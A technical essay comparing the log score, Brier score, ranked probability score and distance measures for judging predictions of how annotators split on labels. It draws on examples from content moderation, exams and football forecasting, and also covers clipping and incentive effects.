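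Evidence accumulates quickly as people vote. If 100 people split 70 to 30, their votes favor a prediction of 0.7 over 0.9 by a factor of about 4.7 million. Statisticians call this ratio a *Bayes factor*, and it determines how far the votes should shift someone's belief from one prediction to the other. In *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, Bickel (2007) counts it as a major advantage of the log score that it is the only rule consistent with using Bayes factors to compare forecasters. The log score is also common in training because, as Ziegel notes, minimising its average is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way to fit a statistical model.

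The likelihood interpretation depends on independence. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) makes this point when it uses the log score to evaluate predictions of whether AI systems will complete tasks. If the same ten people label thousands of comments, their shared habits affect many votes at once, and multiplying the probabilities gives a Bayes factor that overstates the evidence. The average score is still a fair estimate of the expected penalty for those annotators.

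With base-2 logarithms, the average log score penalty is also the number of bits per vote needed to transmit the votes using a code built from the system's predictions. For the 70/30 comment, a prediction of 0.7 takes 0.88 bits per vote and a prediction of 0.9 takes 1.10. A prediction of 0.5, which requires no knowledge of the comment, takes one bit per vote, so it scores better than a prediction of 0.9.

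### Should the probabilities of unchosen labels matter?

A scoring rule is *local* if the penalty depends only on the probability given to the label that the annotator chose. When there are more than two labels, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that is local. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in the 1960s for smooth scoring functions, and McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* showed that smoothness is unnecessary. With two labels, every scoring rule is local, because the probability of one label fixes the probability of the other.

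To see what difference locality makes, suppose annotators classify a comment as an insult, a threat, hate speech or harmless, and one of them chooses "insult".

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "insult" | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Probabilities of the other labels | 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 |
| Log score | 0.511 | 0.654 |
| Brier score | 0.320 | 0.307 |

System A gave the observed answer a higher probability but has the worse Brier score, because it concentrated the rest of its probability on one label. Supporters of the log score object that the vote for "insult" contains no evidence about how to divide probability among the other labels.

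Bickel illustrates this problem with a decision analysis course at Stanford, where students taking a multiple-choice exam stated a probability for each of four answers. The course used the log score. If it had used the quadratic score, which is the Brier score with the sign reversed and a constant added, some student on every question would have scored at least as well as a classmate who gave the correct answer a higher probability. On one question, the most extreme such case would have involved 28% of the class.

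The fairness argument is weaker for annotator predictions because an item can have many votes, whereas an exam question has one correct answer and gives each student a single score. With enough votes, the annotators choose most of the labels that have appreciable support, and both scores then depend on the probability given to each of those labels. The scores still differ for labels that nobody on the panel chose, because the log score doesn't depend on how the system divides probability among them, while the Brier score is lower if the system divides it evenly.

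### Selten's case for the Brier score

The Brier score's best-known defence comes from experimental economics. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, wanted a way to compare theories that predict how likely each result of an experiment is. He proved that only the quadratic rule meets four conditions, apart from changes of scale:

- Renumbering the labels does not change the score.
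- Adding a label with zero probability does not change the score.
- The rule is strictly proper.
- The rule is *neutral*: the divergence is the same if the prediction and the true distribution trade places.

The log and spherical scores satisfy all of Selten's conditions except neutrality, so the argument for the Brier score depends on that condition. Suppose one theory predicts 0.7, another predicts 0.9, and exactly one is right. Under the Brier score, the wrong theory's expected score is worse by 0.08 in either case. Under the log score, it is worse by 0.154 if the truth is 0.7 but only by 0.116 if the truth is 0.9. Neutrality rules out this advantage for the more cautious theory.

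Selten also argued that the log score is hypersensitive to small differences between small probabilities. If a system predicts that 60% of people will call a comment offensive when the true share is 50%, the Brier and log divergences are both 0.02. If it predicts 1% when the true share is 11%, the error is still ten percentage points and the Brier divergence is still 0.02, but the log divergence is 0.169. If the system predicts zero for a label that one person in a million would choose, its expected log penalty is infinite, however accurate it is otherwise.

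Neutrality requires the same penalty for predicting that 1% of people would call a comment offensive when nobody would as for predicting zero when 1% would. Defenders of the log score can argue that this is the wrong requirement, because only the second error rules out an answer that an annotator will eventually give.

Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, describe a related defence of the log score, which is that it suits a gambler whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth. Such a gambler divides a stake among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, and loses everything if the outcome that occurs had no money on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends the log score for a similar reason where false confidence could be catastrophic. If a model predicts 0.99 and the event does not happen, the log penalty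 is 4.6, while the Brier penalty, summed over both outcomes, is 1.96.

Researchers also disagree about whether a prediction closer to the truth should always score better. Bickel recounts that Daniel Friedman proposed requiring this of scoring rules and proved that the quadratic and spherical scores meet the requirement for some measure of distance. Friedman conjectured that the log score does not meet it for any. Robert Nau replied that the requirement adds little beyond a consistent ordering of distributions, which is hard to justify as a goal. On the 70/30 comment, the log score favors 0.48 over 0.9, although 0.9 is slightly closer to 0.7 in percentage points. This is a fault only if closeness should be measured in percentage points.

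Selten's objection that the log score is hypersensitive is more convincing when some votes are mistakes. Suppose everyone would call a comment harmless after reading it properly, but one vote in 100 is a random click, so that 0.5% of votes say "offensive". A system that gives "offensive" a one-in-a-million chance has a log divergence of about 0.038, roughly the same as if it missed the 70/30 split by 13 percentage points. The Brier divergence is 0.00005 for the first error and 0.034 for the second. The log score therefore treats failing to anticipate a few misclicks as being as bad as a serious error about real disagreement, which is hard to defend if the aim is to predict people's opinions.

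*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports the same problem in event forecasting. When some recorded outcomes are wrong, a forecaster can improve its log score by keeping its predictions away from 0 and 1, even if the true probabilities are more extreme. These errors also shift the best prediction under the Brier score, but near 0 and 1 the penalty changes so little that the shift rarely matters.

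### Which decisions each rule emphasizes

To make the dispute concrete, suppose a platform hides a comment when the predicted share of offended readers exceeds some threshold. A prediction causes harm only if it and the true share are on opposite sides of the threshold, and the harm depends on how far the true share is from the threshold. For yes/no labels, every proper scoring rule is a weighted combination of the penalties for all possible thresholds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* attributes this result to Mark Schervish, who published it in 1989.

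The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The log score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%. The log score therefore better suits users who need to distinguish one objector in 1,000 from one in 100. That distinction matters little to a platform that will never set a threshold below 10%.

Users with a particular threshold in mind may prefer a different rule. Merkle and Steyvers study a family of rules that weight each threshold t by t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1). The family includes the log score (α = β = 0) and the Brier score (α = β = 1). When α and β are both positive, the rule emphasizes thresholds around α/(α + β). A platform that hides comments when at least a quarter of readers would be offended could reasonably choose α = 1 and β = 3.

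With α = 30 and β = 90, the rule still emphasizes 0.25, but the penalty barely changes over much of the range. Merkle and Steyvers calculate that someone who always predicts 0.85 would score practically the same as someone who always predicts 0.5. The rule is still strictly proper, but it would give almost no incentive to distinguish a 70/30 comment from one on which nearly everyone agrees.

They also compared the rules on real forecasts of world events. For ten people who answered the same 21 yes/no questions, the correlation between the Brier and log score rankings was only 0.15. One person came third under the Brier score and last under the log score, mainly because of a few extreme forecasts that were wrong. Ten forecasters are too few to show how often this happens. Bickel added up the Stanford students' scores over 15 questions and found a correlation of 0.991 between the rankings under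 the two rules. However, those students knew that the log score would determine their marks, so they had a strong reason to avoid probabilities near zero.

### Zero probabilities and clipping

If a system gives zero probability to a label that an annotator chooses, the log penalty is infinite, and so is the system's average penalty. Evaluators usually prevent this by *clipping*, replacing any probability below a small constant with that constant. The size of the constant then has a large effect on the results.

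In an example from Rizzi and colleagues, a soft label of 70/30 and a prediction of 100/0 give a cross-entropy of 8.2893. Without clipping, the value would be infinite. They evidently replaced the zero with 10⁻¹², since 0.3 × −ln(10⁻¹²) = 0.3 × 27.631 = 8.2893. For a soft label of 90/10 and the same prediction, they give 2.7631, which is 0.1 × 27.631.

| Constant used in place of zero | Soft label 70/30, prediction 100/0 | Soft label 90/10, prediction 100/0 |
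|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.07 | 0.69 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.14 | 1.38 |
| 10⁻¹² | 8.29 | 2.76 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10.36 | 3.45 |

None of these numbers describes the prediction better than the others. Rizzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method used to keep cross-entropy finite greatly affects its range.

The clipping constant can also decide which system wins. Suppose every comment in a test splits 70/30. One system always predicts 0.5, for an expected log penalty of 0.693. A second system predicts the correct 0.7 on 95% of the comments and 1 on the other 5%. With a constant of 10⁻³, the second system's average penalty is 0.95 × 0.611 + 0.05 × 2.07 = 0.684, so it wins. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹² raises that penalty to 0.95 × 0.611 + 0.05 × 8.29 = 0.995, so it loses. The Brier score needs no clipping, and the second system wins with a penalty of 0.429 against 0.50.

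Clipping can also make the log score improper. If the software raises low probabilities to a small constant without lowering the others, the adjusted probabilities add up to more than 1, and a system can reduce its expected penalty by predicting zero. Suppose the constant is 10⁻³ and 0.2% of people would call a comment offensive. The expected penalty is 0.0144 for an honest prediction but 0.002 × 6.908 = 0.0138 for a prediction of zero. This incentive exists for any true share between the constant and about 2.7 times the constant. The incentive is negligible when the constant is 10⁻¹², but it could matter if an evaluator chose a larger constant to keep penalties moderate.

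Another option is to mix each prediction with a small amount of the uniform distribution and score the mixture, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. With a 1% mixture and two labels, a system scores best on the 70/30 comment by submitting 0.702, which the mixing turns into 0.7. The distortion is small but grows with the amount of mixing. A cleaner solution is for the evaluator to announce a minimum probability in advance and require systems to keep every probability at or above it.

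The Brier score avoids the problem because its penalty never exceeds 2. *RCProb* (2026), which evaluates a method for extracting simple rules from classifiers, reports the Brier score next to the log score partly because the Brier score does not depend on clipping. But because its penalty is limited, the Brier score barely distinguishes a system that rules out a minority answer from one that only underestimates it. On the 70/30 comment, the expected penalty is 0.588 for giving the majority label a probability of 0.99 and 0.600 for giving it a probability of 1.

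### Labels that few people choose

Zeros become more common as the number of possible labels increases. *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset in which annotators labeled words in tweets with one of 17 part-of-speech tags, with an average of only five votes per word. In this dataset and in a set of images with about 2.5 votes each, nobody chose the correct label for 11% of the items.

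The log penalty includes only labels that annotators chose, so a label with no votes does not make it infinite. But with five votes per word, many labels that a larger panel would sometimes have chosen get no votes, and a system trained on those votes may learn to give them almost no probability. If an annotator in the test set then chooses one of them, the penalty can be very large.

Uma and colleagues tried to avoid this by making the soft labels with the *softmax* function instead of dividing each label's votes by the total. Softmax raises e to the power of each vote count and then divides by the sum of those powers. A label with no votes contributes e⁰ = 1, so it still receives some probability. Softmax improved accuracy from 79.0% to 80.0% on parts of speech and from 83.5% to 84.9% on the images with few votes. On CIFAR-10H, which has far more votes per image, it reduced accuracy from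 66.6% to 65.5%.

Softmax suits some datasets and not others because its effect depends on the number of votes per item. If five people label a word and split four to one, with 17 possible tags, the ordinary soft label is 80% and 20%. Softmax changes this to 75.5% and 3.8%, and divides the remaining 20.7% among the 15 tags that nobody chose. With many votes, softmax can instead erase the disagreement. Uma and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a deer that 33 people labelled "dog", 13 "deer" and 4 "horse". Softmax gives "dog" more than 99.9999% of the probability.

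Softmax may help a system find the correct label, but it produces a poor estimate of how people split. A strictly proper score against softmax labels rewards a system for predicting the altered shares. Evaluators should therefore score against the original votes, even if developers use softmax in training. The benefits of softmax in training also vary by task. In *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Wright and Augenstein (2022) tested systems on data from different sources than the training data. Softmax labels worked well for judging whether one sentence supports another, but they produced much worse classifiers for toxic comments than methods that model each annotator's reliability.

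In Uma and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10H, the log score separated two networks with similar accuracy. A network trained on the correct labels had an accuracy of 65.2% and one trained on people's votes had 66.6%, but their average log penalties against the votes were 2.61 and 1.11. Giving each of the ten categories a probability of 10% would give a penalty of 2.30, assuming natural logarithms, so the network trained on correct labels was worse than a uniform guess at predicting how people would answer. A Brier score would have helped to show whether this came from moderate errors on many images or extreme errors on a few.

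The Brier score has a different weakness when there are many labels. The penalty for leaving out a minority can be very small if the minority's votes are scattered. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 100 labels that applies directly to annotators. Suppose 90.1% of people choose the leading label and 0.1% choose each of the other 99. A system that puts all its probability on the leading label has an expected Brier penalty of 0.198, compared with 0.188 for a perfect prediction. The spherical penalties differ by only about 0.0001. The log penalty is infinite for the first system and 0.778 for the perfect one.

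Nearly one person in ten disagrees with the majority here, but missing them all raises the Brier penalty by only 0.01. The increase would be 0.02 if they had all chosen the same alternative label, because the Brier score squares the error on each label, and the squares of several small errors add up to less than the square of their sum.

Shao and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained language models with the Brier and spherical scores instead of the log score. They wanted the models to leave a little probability for every possible next word, but the bounded scores gave too little incentive to do so. They therefore added a log penalty only for words whose probability fell below a chosen minimum. The combined rule is still strictly proper for the smoothed distribution they wanted the models to learn. An evaluator of annotator predictions could use a similar rule to penalize giving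 a label too little probability, while scoring larger shares as the Brier score does. The evaluator would still have to raise predictions of exactly zero to some minimum probability.

### The two rules in recent work on language models

Several recent projects use these rules to evaluate language models, but on targets other than annotator disagreement. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the Brier score to grade models' forecasts of future events. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) also uses the Brier score and starts from crowd votes, but it scores the results against a single correct label for each item, so a method can do well by finding that label without predicting how people would split. The closest evidence on disagreement still comes from Tao and colleagues, who found that fitting the temperature to all the votes improved one model's log score on CIFAR-10H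 far more than its Brier score. One would expect this if the main benefit was to correct a few extreme predictions.

The choice of rule also matters when the score is only part of a reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models to answer a question and state their confidence. The model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0. If its answer has probability p of being correct and it states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model has an incentive to choose the answer most likely to be right.

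With the log score at the same weight, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which falls as p rises from zero to about 0.27, where it is −0.31. A model whose best answer has a 27% chance of being correct would therefore get a higher expected reward, zero, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

The same thing could happen if a developer rewarded a model both for naming a label that a random annotator agrees with and for predicting what share of people would choose it. On an item where the most popular of many labels has only 27% support, using the log score for the prediction would encourage the model to name a label that nobody would choose. The developer could avoid this by giving the log score less weight or by having the model predict the share for every label instead of only the one it names.

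## Ordered labels, the ranked probability score and its critics

Many annotation tasks ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. Suppose people rate how offensive a comment is on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and one of them answers 5. A system that predicted 4 with certainty seems closer than one that predicted 1 with certainty. But the Brier score gives both a penalty of 2, and the log score gives both an infinite penalty, because neither rule uses the order of the labels.

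### A score built from cut points

The meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed a score for ordered labels in 1969. A five-point scale has four *cut points*, one between each pair of neighboring ratings. Each cut point poses a yes/no question, such as whether the rating is 2 or lower. Let Q_c be the predicted probability of a rating of c or lower, and let O_c be 1 if the observed rating is c or lower and 0 if it is higher. The *ranked probability score* (RPS) is

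RPS = Σ_c (Q_c − O_c)²

where c runs over the cut points. If the annotator answers 5, O_c is 0 at all four. A system that predicted 4 with certainty is wrong only at the last cut point, so its penalty is 1. A system that predicted 1 is wrong at all four, so its penalty is 4. Many authors divide the sum by the number of cut points to keep it between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect rankings on a given scale.

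Each term in the sum is the Brier score for one yes/no question, in the version that uses only one of the two squares. The expected value of each term is lowest when the predicted cumulative probability equals the true one. Only the true distribution achieves this at every cut point, because the cumulative probabilities determine the probability of each rating, so the RPS is strictly proper. With two labels there is a single cut point, and the RPS ranks predictions for the 70/30 comment exactly as the Brier score does.

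If P_c is the share of the population that would answer c or lower, the expected penalty is

Σ_c P_c(1 − P_c) + Σ_c (Q_c − P_c)²

The first sum is the entropy and the second is the divergence, also called the *Cramér distance*. An alternative measure, the Wasserstein distance, adds up the absolute gaps instead of their squares.

Unlike the Brier entropy, the RPS entropy depends on how far apart the answers are. If half the annotators answer 4 and half answer 5, the RPS entropy is 0.25. If half answer 1 and half answer 5, it is 1.0. The Brier entropy is 0.5 in both cases. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) cites a recommendation by Krüger and Pavlova to use the RPS entropy as a measure of uncertainty in economic data sorted into ranges. It could also identify the comments that divide annotators most.

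A scoring rule is *sensitive to distance* if moving some of a prediction's probability closer to the observed label always improves its score. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) takes this definition from Staël von Holstein (1970) and uses the RPS to reward peer reviewers for their ratings. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) illustrates the property with forecasts of wind power, divided into five ranges. Three forecasters each gave a probability of 0.6 to the middle range, which occurred, but distributed the other 0.4 differently. The table converts their scores to penalties.

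| Where the remaining 0.4 went | Log score | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the other four ranges | 0.511 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The two neighboring ranges | 0.511 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| The two extreme ranges | 0.511 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The Brier score favors the forecaster who spread the remainder evenly, while the RPS favors the one who kept it near the outcome.

### When people split between the extremes

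Suppose half the population would rate a comment 1 and the other half would rate it 5. The true cumulative share is then 0.5 at every cut point. The table gives the divergence of four imperfect predictions.

| Prediction | RPS | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on each rating | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Half on 2, half on 4 | 0.50 | 1.0 | infinite |
| All on 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | infinite |
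| All on 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | infinite |

The prediction of half on 2 and half on 4 has cumulative shares of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These are wrong by 0.5 at the first and last cut points and correct at the other two, so the RPS divergence is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The Brier score uses the error on each rating separately, which is 0.5 for four of the ratings.

The RPS gives this prediction a better score than putting everything on 1, because the prediction shows two opposed groups of similar size, although it understates how far apart they are. The Brier score gives a better score to "all on 1", which gets half the population exactly right and misses the other half completely. A moderator who wants to know whether a comment divides people would learn more from the first prediction. The log score distinguishes only the uniform prediction from the rest, because all the others give zero probability to a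 rating that half the population would choose.

The RPS does not distinguish here between a system that expects everyone to be neutral and one that expects everyone to be at one extreme. Any prediction that puts all the probability on a single rating gets a divergence of 1.0, because the predicted cumulative share is then 0 or 1 at each cut point, and both are 0.5 away from the true share. The Brier score does distinguish the two predictions, giving a divergence of 1.5 for the neutral one and 0.5 for the extreme one.

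If a system correctly predicts this split, with half the probability on 1 and half on 5, the penalty for a vote is 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 whichever rating the annotator gives. A vote for 3, to which the system gave zero probability, gets the same penalty as a vote for 1, so the penalty for a single vote no longer indicates whether that vote was surprising. The rule is still strictly proper, because a system that gave 3 some probability would have scored better on votes for 3.

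This also matters for other uses of the RPS. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) uses it to decide which ratings to include in a list of plausible answers. A rating is included if its penalty under the system's prediction is low enough. For a prediction split evenly between 1 and 5, a plain version of this method would include all five ratings or none.

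### The dispute in football forecasting

The main argument over sensitivity to distance concerns football matches, whose results have a natural order of home win, draw and away win. *Solving the Problem of Inadequate Scoring Rules* (Constantinou and Fenton, 2012) argued for the RPS, and *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (Wheatcroft, 2021) argued against it in the same journal.

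Constantinou and Fenton reasoned that a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. If the home team leads by one goal, the visitors need one goal to draw and two to win. Constantinou and Fenton found nine earlier studies that had evaluated football forecasts with an explicit scoring rule, and none of those rules took this order into account. They invented five matches, each with a result and two competing forecasts, and said which forecast should score better. The RPS gave the better score to the forecast they chose in all five matches, and none of the rules from the earlier studies did so in all five.

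The first two matches are easy. The table shows the other three, using the probabilities Wheatcroft reproduces. Constantinou and Fenton favored forecast A each time.

| Match and result | Forecast (home, draw, away) | Log score | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, draw | A: 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 1.204 | 0.735 | 0.245 |
| | B: 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.204 | 0.860 | 0.370 |
| 4, home win | A: 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.511 | 0.245 | 0.183 |
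| | B: 0.60, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.511 | 0.245 | 0.223 |
| 5, home win | A: 0.57, 0.33, 0.10 | 0.562 | 0.304 | 0.195 |
| | B: 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.511 | 0.240 | 0.200 |

Constantinou and Fenton admit that match 5 is the most controversial. Forecast B gave the actual result a higher probability, but they considered forecast A more indicative of a home win because A gave the away win only 10%. They gave the example of a gambler betting that the home team would not lose, for whom A would have been more useful.

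Wheatcroft's main objection is that nobody can tell from a single result which of two forecasts is better. In match 1, forecast A gave a home win a probability of 1, forecast B gave it 0.9, and the home team won. If the true probability was 0.9, B was the better forecast despite its worse score, and A would eventually fail badly in a long series of such matches. The benchmarks therefore test whether a rule agrees with their designers' intuitions about particular results, not whether it identifies good forecasters.

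He also answers the argument about the gambler, saying that someone who only wants to know whether the home team will avoid defeat should merge the home win and the draw into one outcome and score that yes/no forecast separately. A forecaster could be good at predicting away wins but poor at telling home wins from draws.

Finally, he considers a version of match 5 in which a home win is certain. He finds it counterintuitive that A still has the better RPS, even though it gives less probability than B to the only possible result. If A moved just three percentage points from the draw to the away win, B would have the better RPS.

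Whether this is a fault depends on what the labels mean. Suppose the labels are "not offensive", "mildly offensive" and "very offensive", and everyone rates a comment "not offensive". Forecast A predicted that 10% of people would rate it "very offensive", and forecast B predicted 20%. Many moderators would prefer A, even though its prediction for "not offensive" is three percentage points further from the truth. By contrast, the order of the results doesn't matter to a gambler who bet on the home team, because he loses the whole stake whether the team draws or loses.

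### How quickly each rule finds the better forecaster

Wheatcroft also ran two simulations. In the first, he took one of the five pairs of forecasts, repeatedly picked A or B with equal probability, and drew a match result from the one he picked. A perfect forecaster always stated the distribution that produced the result, and an imperfect one stated the other. He measured how often each scoring rule gave the perfect forecaster the better average score after a given number of matches.

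The log score did best overall. It clearly beat the others on match 1 when there were many results, and on match 5 for almost every number of results. On match 4, the log and Brier scores performed similarly and the RPS was distinctly worse.

Match 4 shows why. Both forecasts give a home win 0.6, so a home win is no evidence for either, and their log and Brier scores are equal after one. Under the RPS, the forecasts agree at the first cut point and differ only at the second, which separates away wins from everything else. The RPS therefore favors A by 0.04 after a home win or a draw, and favors B by 0.16 after an away win. The difference after a home win only adds noise, because both forecasts predicted that result equally well. The number of results needed is roughly proportional to the variance of the score difference divided by the square of its average. By this approximation, the RPS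 needs about 1.6 times as many results as the other two rules.

The second simulation used realistic probabilities, which Wheatcroft derived from bookmakers' odds on more than 30,000 English matches. For each simulated match, he picked one set of probabilities as the truth, drew a result from it, and picked a similar set as the imperfect forecast. When the two sets could differ by an average of at most 0.01 or 0.025 per outcome, the log score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. When he allowed differences of up to 0.05 or 0.1, the Brier score and the RPS generally did not differ significantly, but the log score still tended to be significantly better than both.

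The log score's advantage is unsurprising, since comparing total log scores means comparing likelihoods. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that this is the most reliable way to tell which of two fully specified distributions produced the data. The simulations are more informative about the size of that advantage and about the Brier score and the RPS, which the lemma does not cover.

The RPS sometimes needs less data than the Brier score. Suppose the true shares on a five-point scale are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and a rival system predicts 5%, 15%, 40%, 25% and 15%, which places people slightly too high. The errors point in the same direction and accumulate at the cut points. By the same approximation, the Brier score needs about 10% more votes than the RPS to favor the true shares. The log score again needs the fewest. Wheatcroft's result for match 4 is therefore a poor guide if systems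 tend to place everyone too high or too low on the scale.

A larger limitation is that no real forecaster is perfect. Wheatcroft acknowledges this and leaves the question of which imperfect forecasts each rule should favor to future work. That question matters most for annotation, where a team usually compares two imperfect systems.

### Locality when an item has many votes

The argument for locality behind the simulations is the same one that other supporters of the log score make. Wheatcroft argues that after a home win, we know almost nothing about how likely a draw or an away win was. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an introduction to scoring football predictions, also calls it "rather unfair" that the Brier score can favor a forecaster who gave the actual result a lower probability.

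As with the exam questions, the argument is weaker when an item has many votes. If all 100 people who rate a comment answer "not offensive", a prediction of 20% for "very offensive" is almost certainly wrong. A comment with only one or two votes is more like a football match, which has a single result.

Football researchers still use the RPS. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) describes it as the conventional score for forecasting papers in the journal that published both sides of the dispute. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) uses it as the main measure for 2,660 matches in Italy's top division because results are ordered, and also reports the log and Brier scores. Outside sport, *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) calls sensitivity to distance essential for evaluating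 systems that predict ordered labels. Like Constantinou and Fenton, it assumes that more distant errors are worse, so it doesn't answer Wheatcroft's objection.

### Problems with rating scales

The RPS needs only the order of the labels as input, but it counts every step between neighboring labels equally. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* presents the RPS as suited to labels that people can rank but whose differences they cannot quantify. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013), however, points out that the penalty grows linearly with distance, which implies that the labels form an interval scale, like degrees on a thermometer.

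The second description is more useful for annotation. The RPS can also be written as the average distance between the observed rating and a rating drawn from the prediction, minus half the average distance between two ratings drawn independently from the prediction. Distance is the number of steps on the scale. If every pair of different labels were one unit apart, the same formula would give half the Brier score. Both rules therefore assume something about the spacing of labels. The Brier score assumes that every pair of different labels is equally far apart, which is hard to believe of "slightly", "very" and "extremely".

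If the step from 3 to 4 matters twice as much as the others, perhaps because moderators intervene at 4, an evaluator can give that cut point double weight. The RPS remains strictly proper as long as every cut point has a positive weight. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that a weighted version for continuous outcomes also keeps the guarantee that the true distribution has the best expected score. Some comparisons come out the same under any positive weights. For the comment that splits people between 1 and 5, "half on 2, half on 4" always beats "all on 1", because both are equally wrong at the first and last cut points but only "all on 1" is wrong at the others.

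The RPS's dependence on the number of labels is harder to defend, because that number is often arbitrary. Suppose a scale has the labels "not offensive", "moderately offensive" and "extremely offensive", with true shares of 30%, 40% and 30%. One system predicts 60%, 10% and 30%, and another predicts 30%, 5% and 65%. Their RPS divergences are 0.09 and 0.12, so the first system does better. If we add "slightly offensive" after "not offensive", and nobody chooses it and neither system predicts it, the first system's error counts at two cut points instead of one. Its divergence doubles to 0.18 while the second system's stays at 0.12, so the second system now does better. Dividing by the number of cut points doesn't change this ranking, because it divides both scores by the same number.

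Adding a label with zero probability leaves the Brier score unchanged, as Selten's condition requires, but it can change the RPS. A team using the RPS should therefore fix the scale before comparing systems and not compare raw scores from five-point and seven-point scales. It could also check whether the ranking of systems stays the same under a reasonable change in the weights.

The middle of the scale causes a different problem. An annotator who chooses 3 may find the comment moderately offensive, have no opinion, or not understand it. Only the first response belongs between 2 and 4. If people use 3 to mean "I can't tell", the RPS scores a prediction of "can't tell" as a near miss when the annotator has a firm opinion on either side.

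The best solution is to offer "no opinion" as a separate answer when collecting the labels. An evaluator can then use the Brier score to score the predicted share of people who will give an opinion, and the RPS to score the predicted distribution of ratings against each rating given. The total is strictly proper as long as some people have an opinion. When an existing dataset combines both meanings in one label, no scoring rule can separate them, but a rule that ignores the order of the labels at least avoids treating the middle label as close to its neighbors.

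### Choosing between the RPS and an order-blind rule

The choice to use the RPS should depend on whether a near miss does less harm than a distant one in the intended use. A near miss usually does less harm if a platform averages the ratings, or if different clients hide comments at different levels of offensiveness. Because the RPS adds up a Brier score for each cut point, it suits an evaluator who expects users to divide the scale in several places and does not know which will matter most. If every user will divide it between 3 and 4, Wheatcroft's advice to the gambler applies, and the evaluator should merge the labels on each side and score the resulting yes/no prediction.

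A scoring rule that ignores the order of the labels makes more sense when each rating leads to a different action, or when the order itself is doubtful. For example, if a rating of 3 sends a comment to a legal team and a 4 sends it to a child safety team, confusing the two ratings may be as harmful as any other mistake.

Both the log and Brier scores can be adapted to take the order of the labels into account. Wheatcroft cites work by Jose, Nau and Winkler that modifies existing rules to make them sensitive to distance. One simple option is to add up the log score at each cut point instead of the Brier score. This score is strictly proper and uses the order, but it gives an infinite penalty if the annotator's rating falls on a side of a cut point to which the system gave zero probability. It would suit someone who accepts the argument about near misses but worries that the RPS penalizes a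 system too little for ignoring a small group at one end of the scale.

Evidence from football cannot show which errors matter in moderation or medicine. A more direct test would replay past decisions using each system's predictions, estimate the harm from the resulting mistakes, and see which scoring rule ranks the systems in the same order as the estimated harm does.

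## The case for measuring distance to the soft label

The log score, the Brier score and the RPS all start by scoring the prediction against one annotator's vote. Many researchers who study disagreement instead measure how far the prediction is from the whole soft label. They want an easily read number that is zero for a perfect match and grows in proportion to the error.

The simplest such measure is the *Manhattan distance*, the sum over labels of the absolute difference between the predicted and observed shares. If a panel splits 70/30 and a system predicts 90/10, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The *Euclidean distance* is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, here √0.08, or about 0.28. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* averages the two distributions to get a midpoint, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that midpoint, and averages the two results.

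Rizzi and colleagues compared these three measures with cross-entropy and concluded that Manhattan and Euclidean distance suit yes/no questions best. LeWiDi, a series of competitions on learning from disagreement, used cross-entropy in 2021 and 2023 but switched to the Manhattan and Wasserstein distances in 2025. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) cited the analysis by Rizzi and colleagues as their reason for the switch. Several people worked on both papers.

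### What a distance should do

Rizzi and colleagues list properties that they think any measure should have. The table gives their verdicts for two labels.

| Property | Requirement | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Manhattan and Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Swapping prediction and target leaves the score unchanged | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boundedness | The score stays within fixed limits | Yes, with clipping | Yes | Yes |
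| Triangle inequality | A detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | If system A is closer to the target than system B is, then A is also closer to B than the target is | No | No | Yes |
| Sum invariance | Adding the same amount to prediction and target does not raise the score | No | No | Yes |
| Best score for a perfect match | No other prediction does as well | Yes | Yes | Yes |
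| Equal penalty for equal error | A smaller error in percentage points always gets a lower penalty | No | No | Yes |
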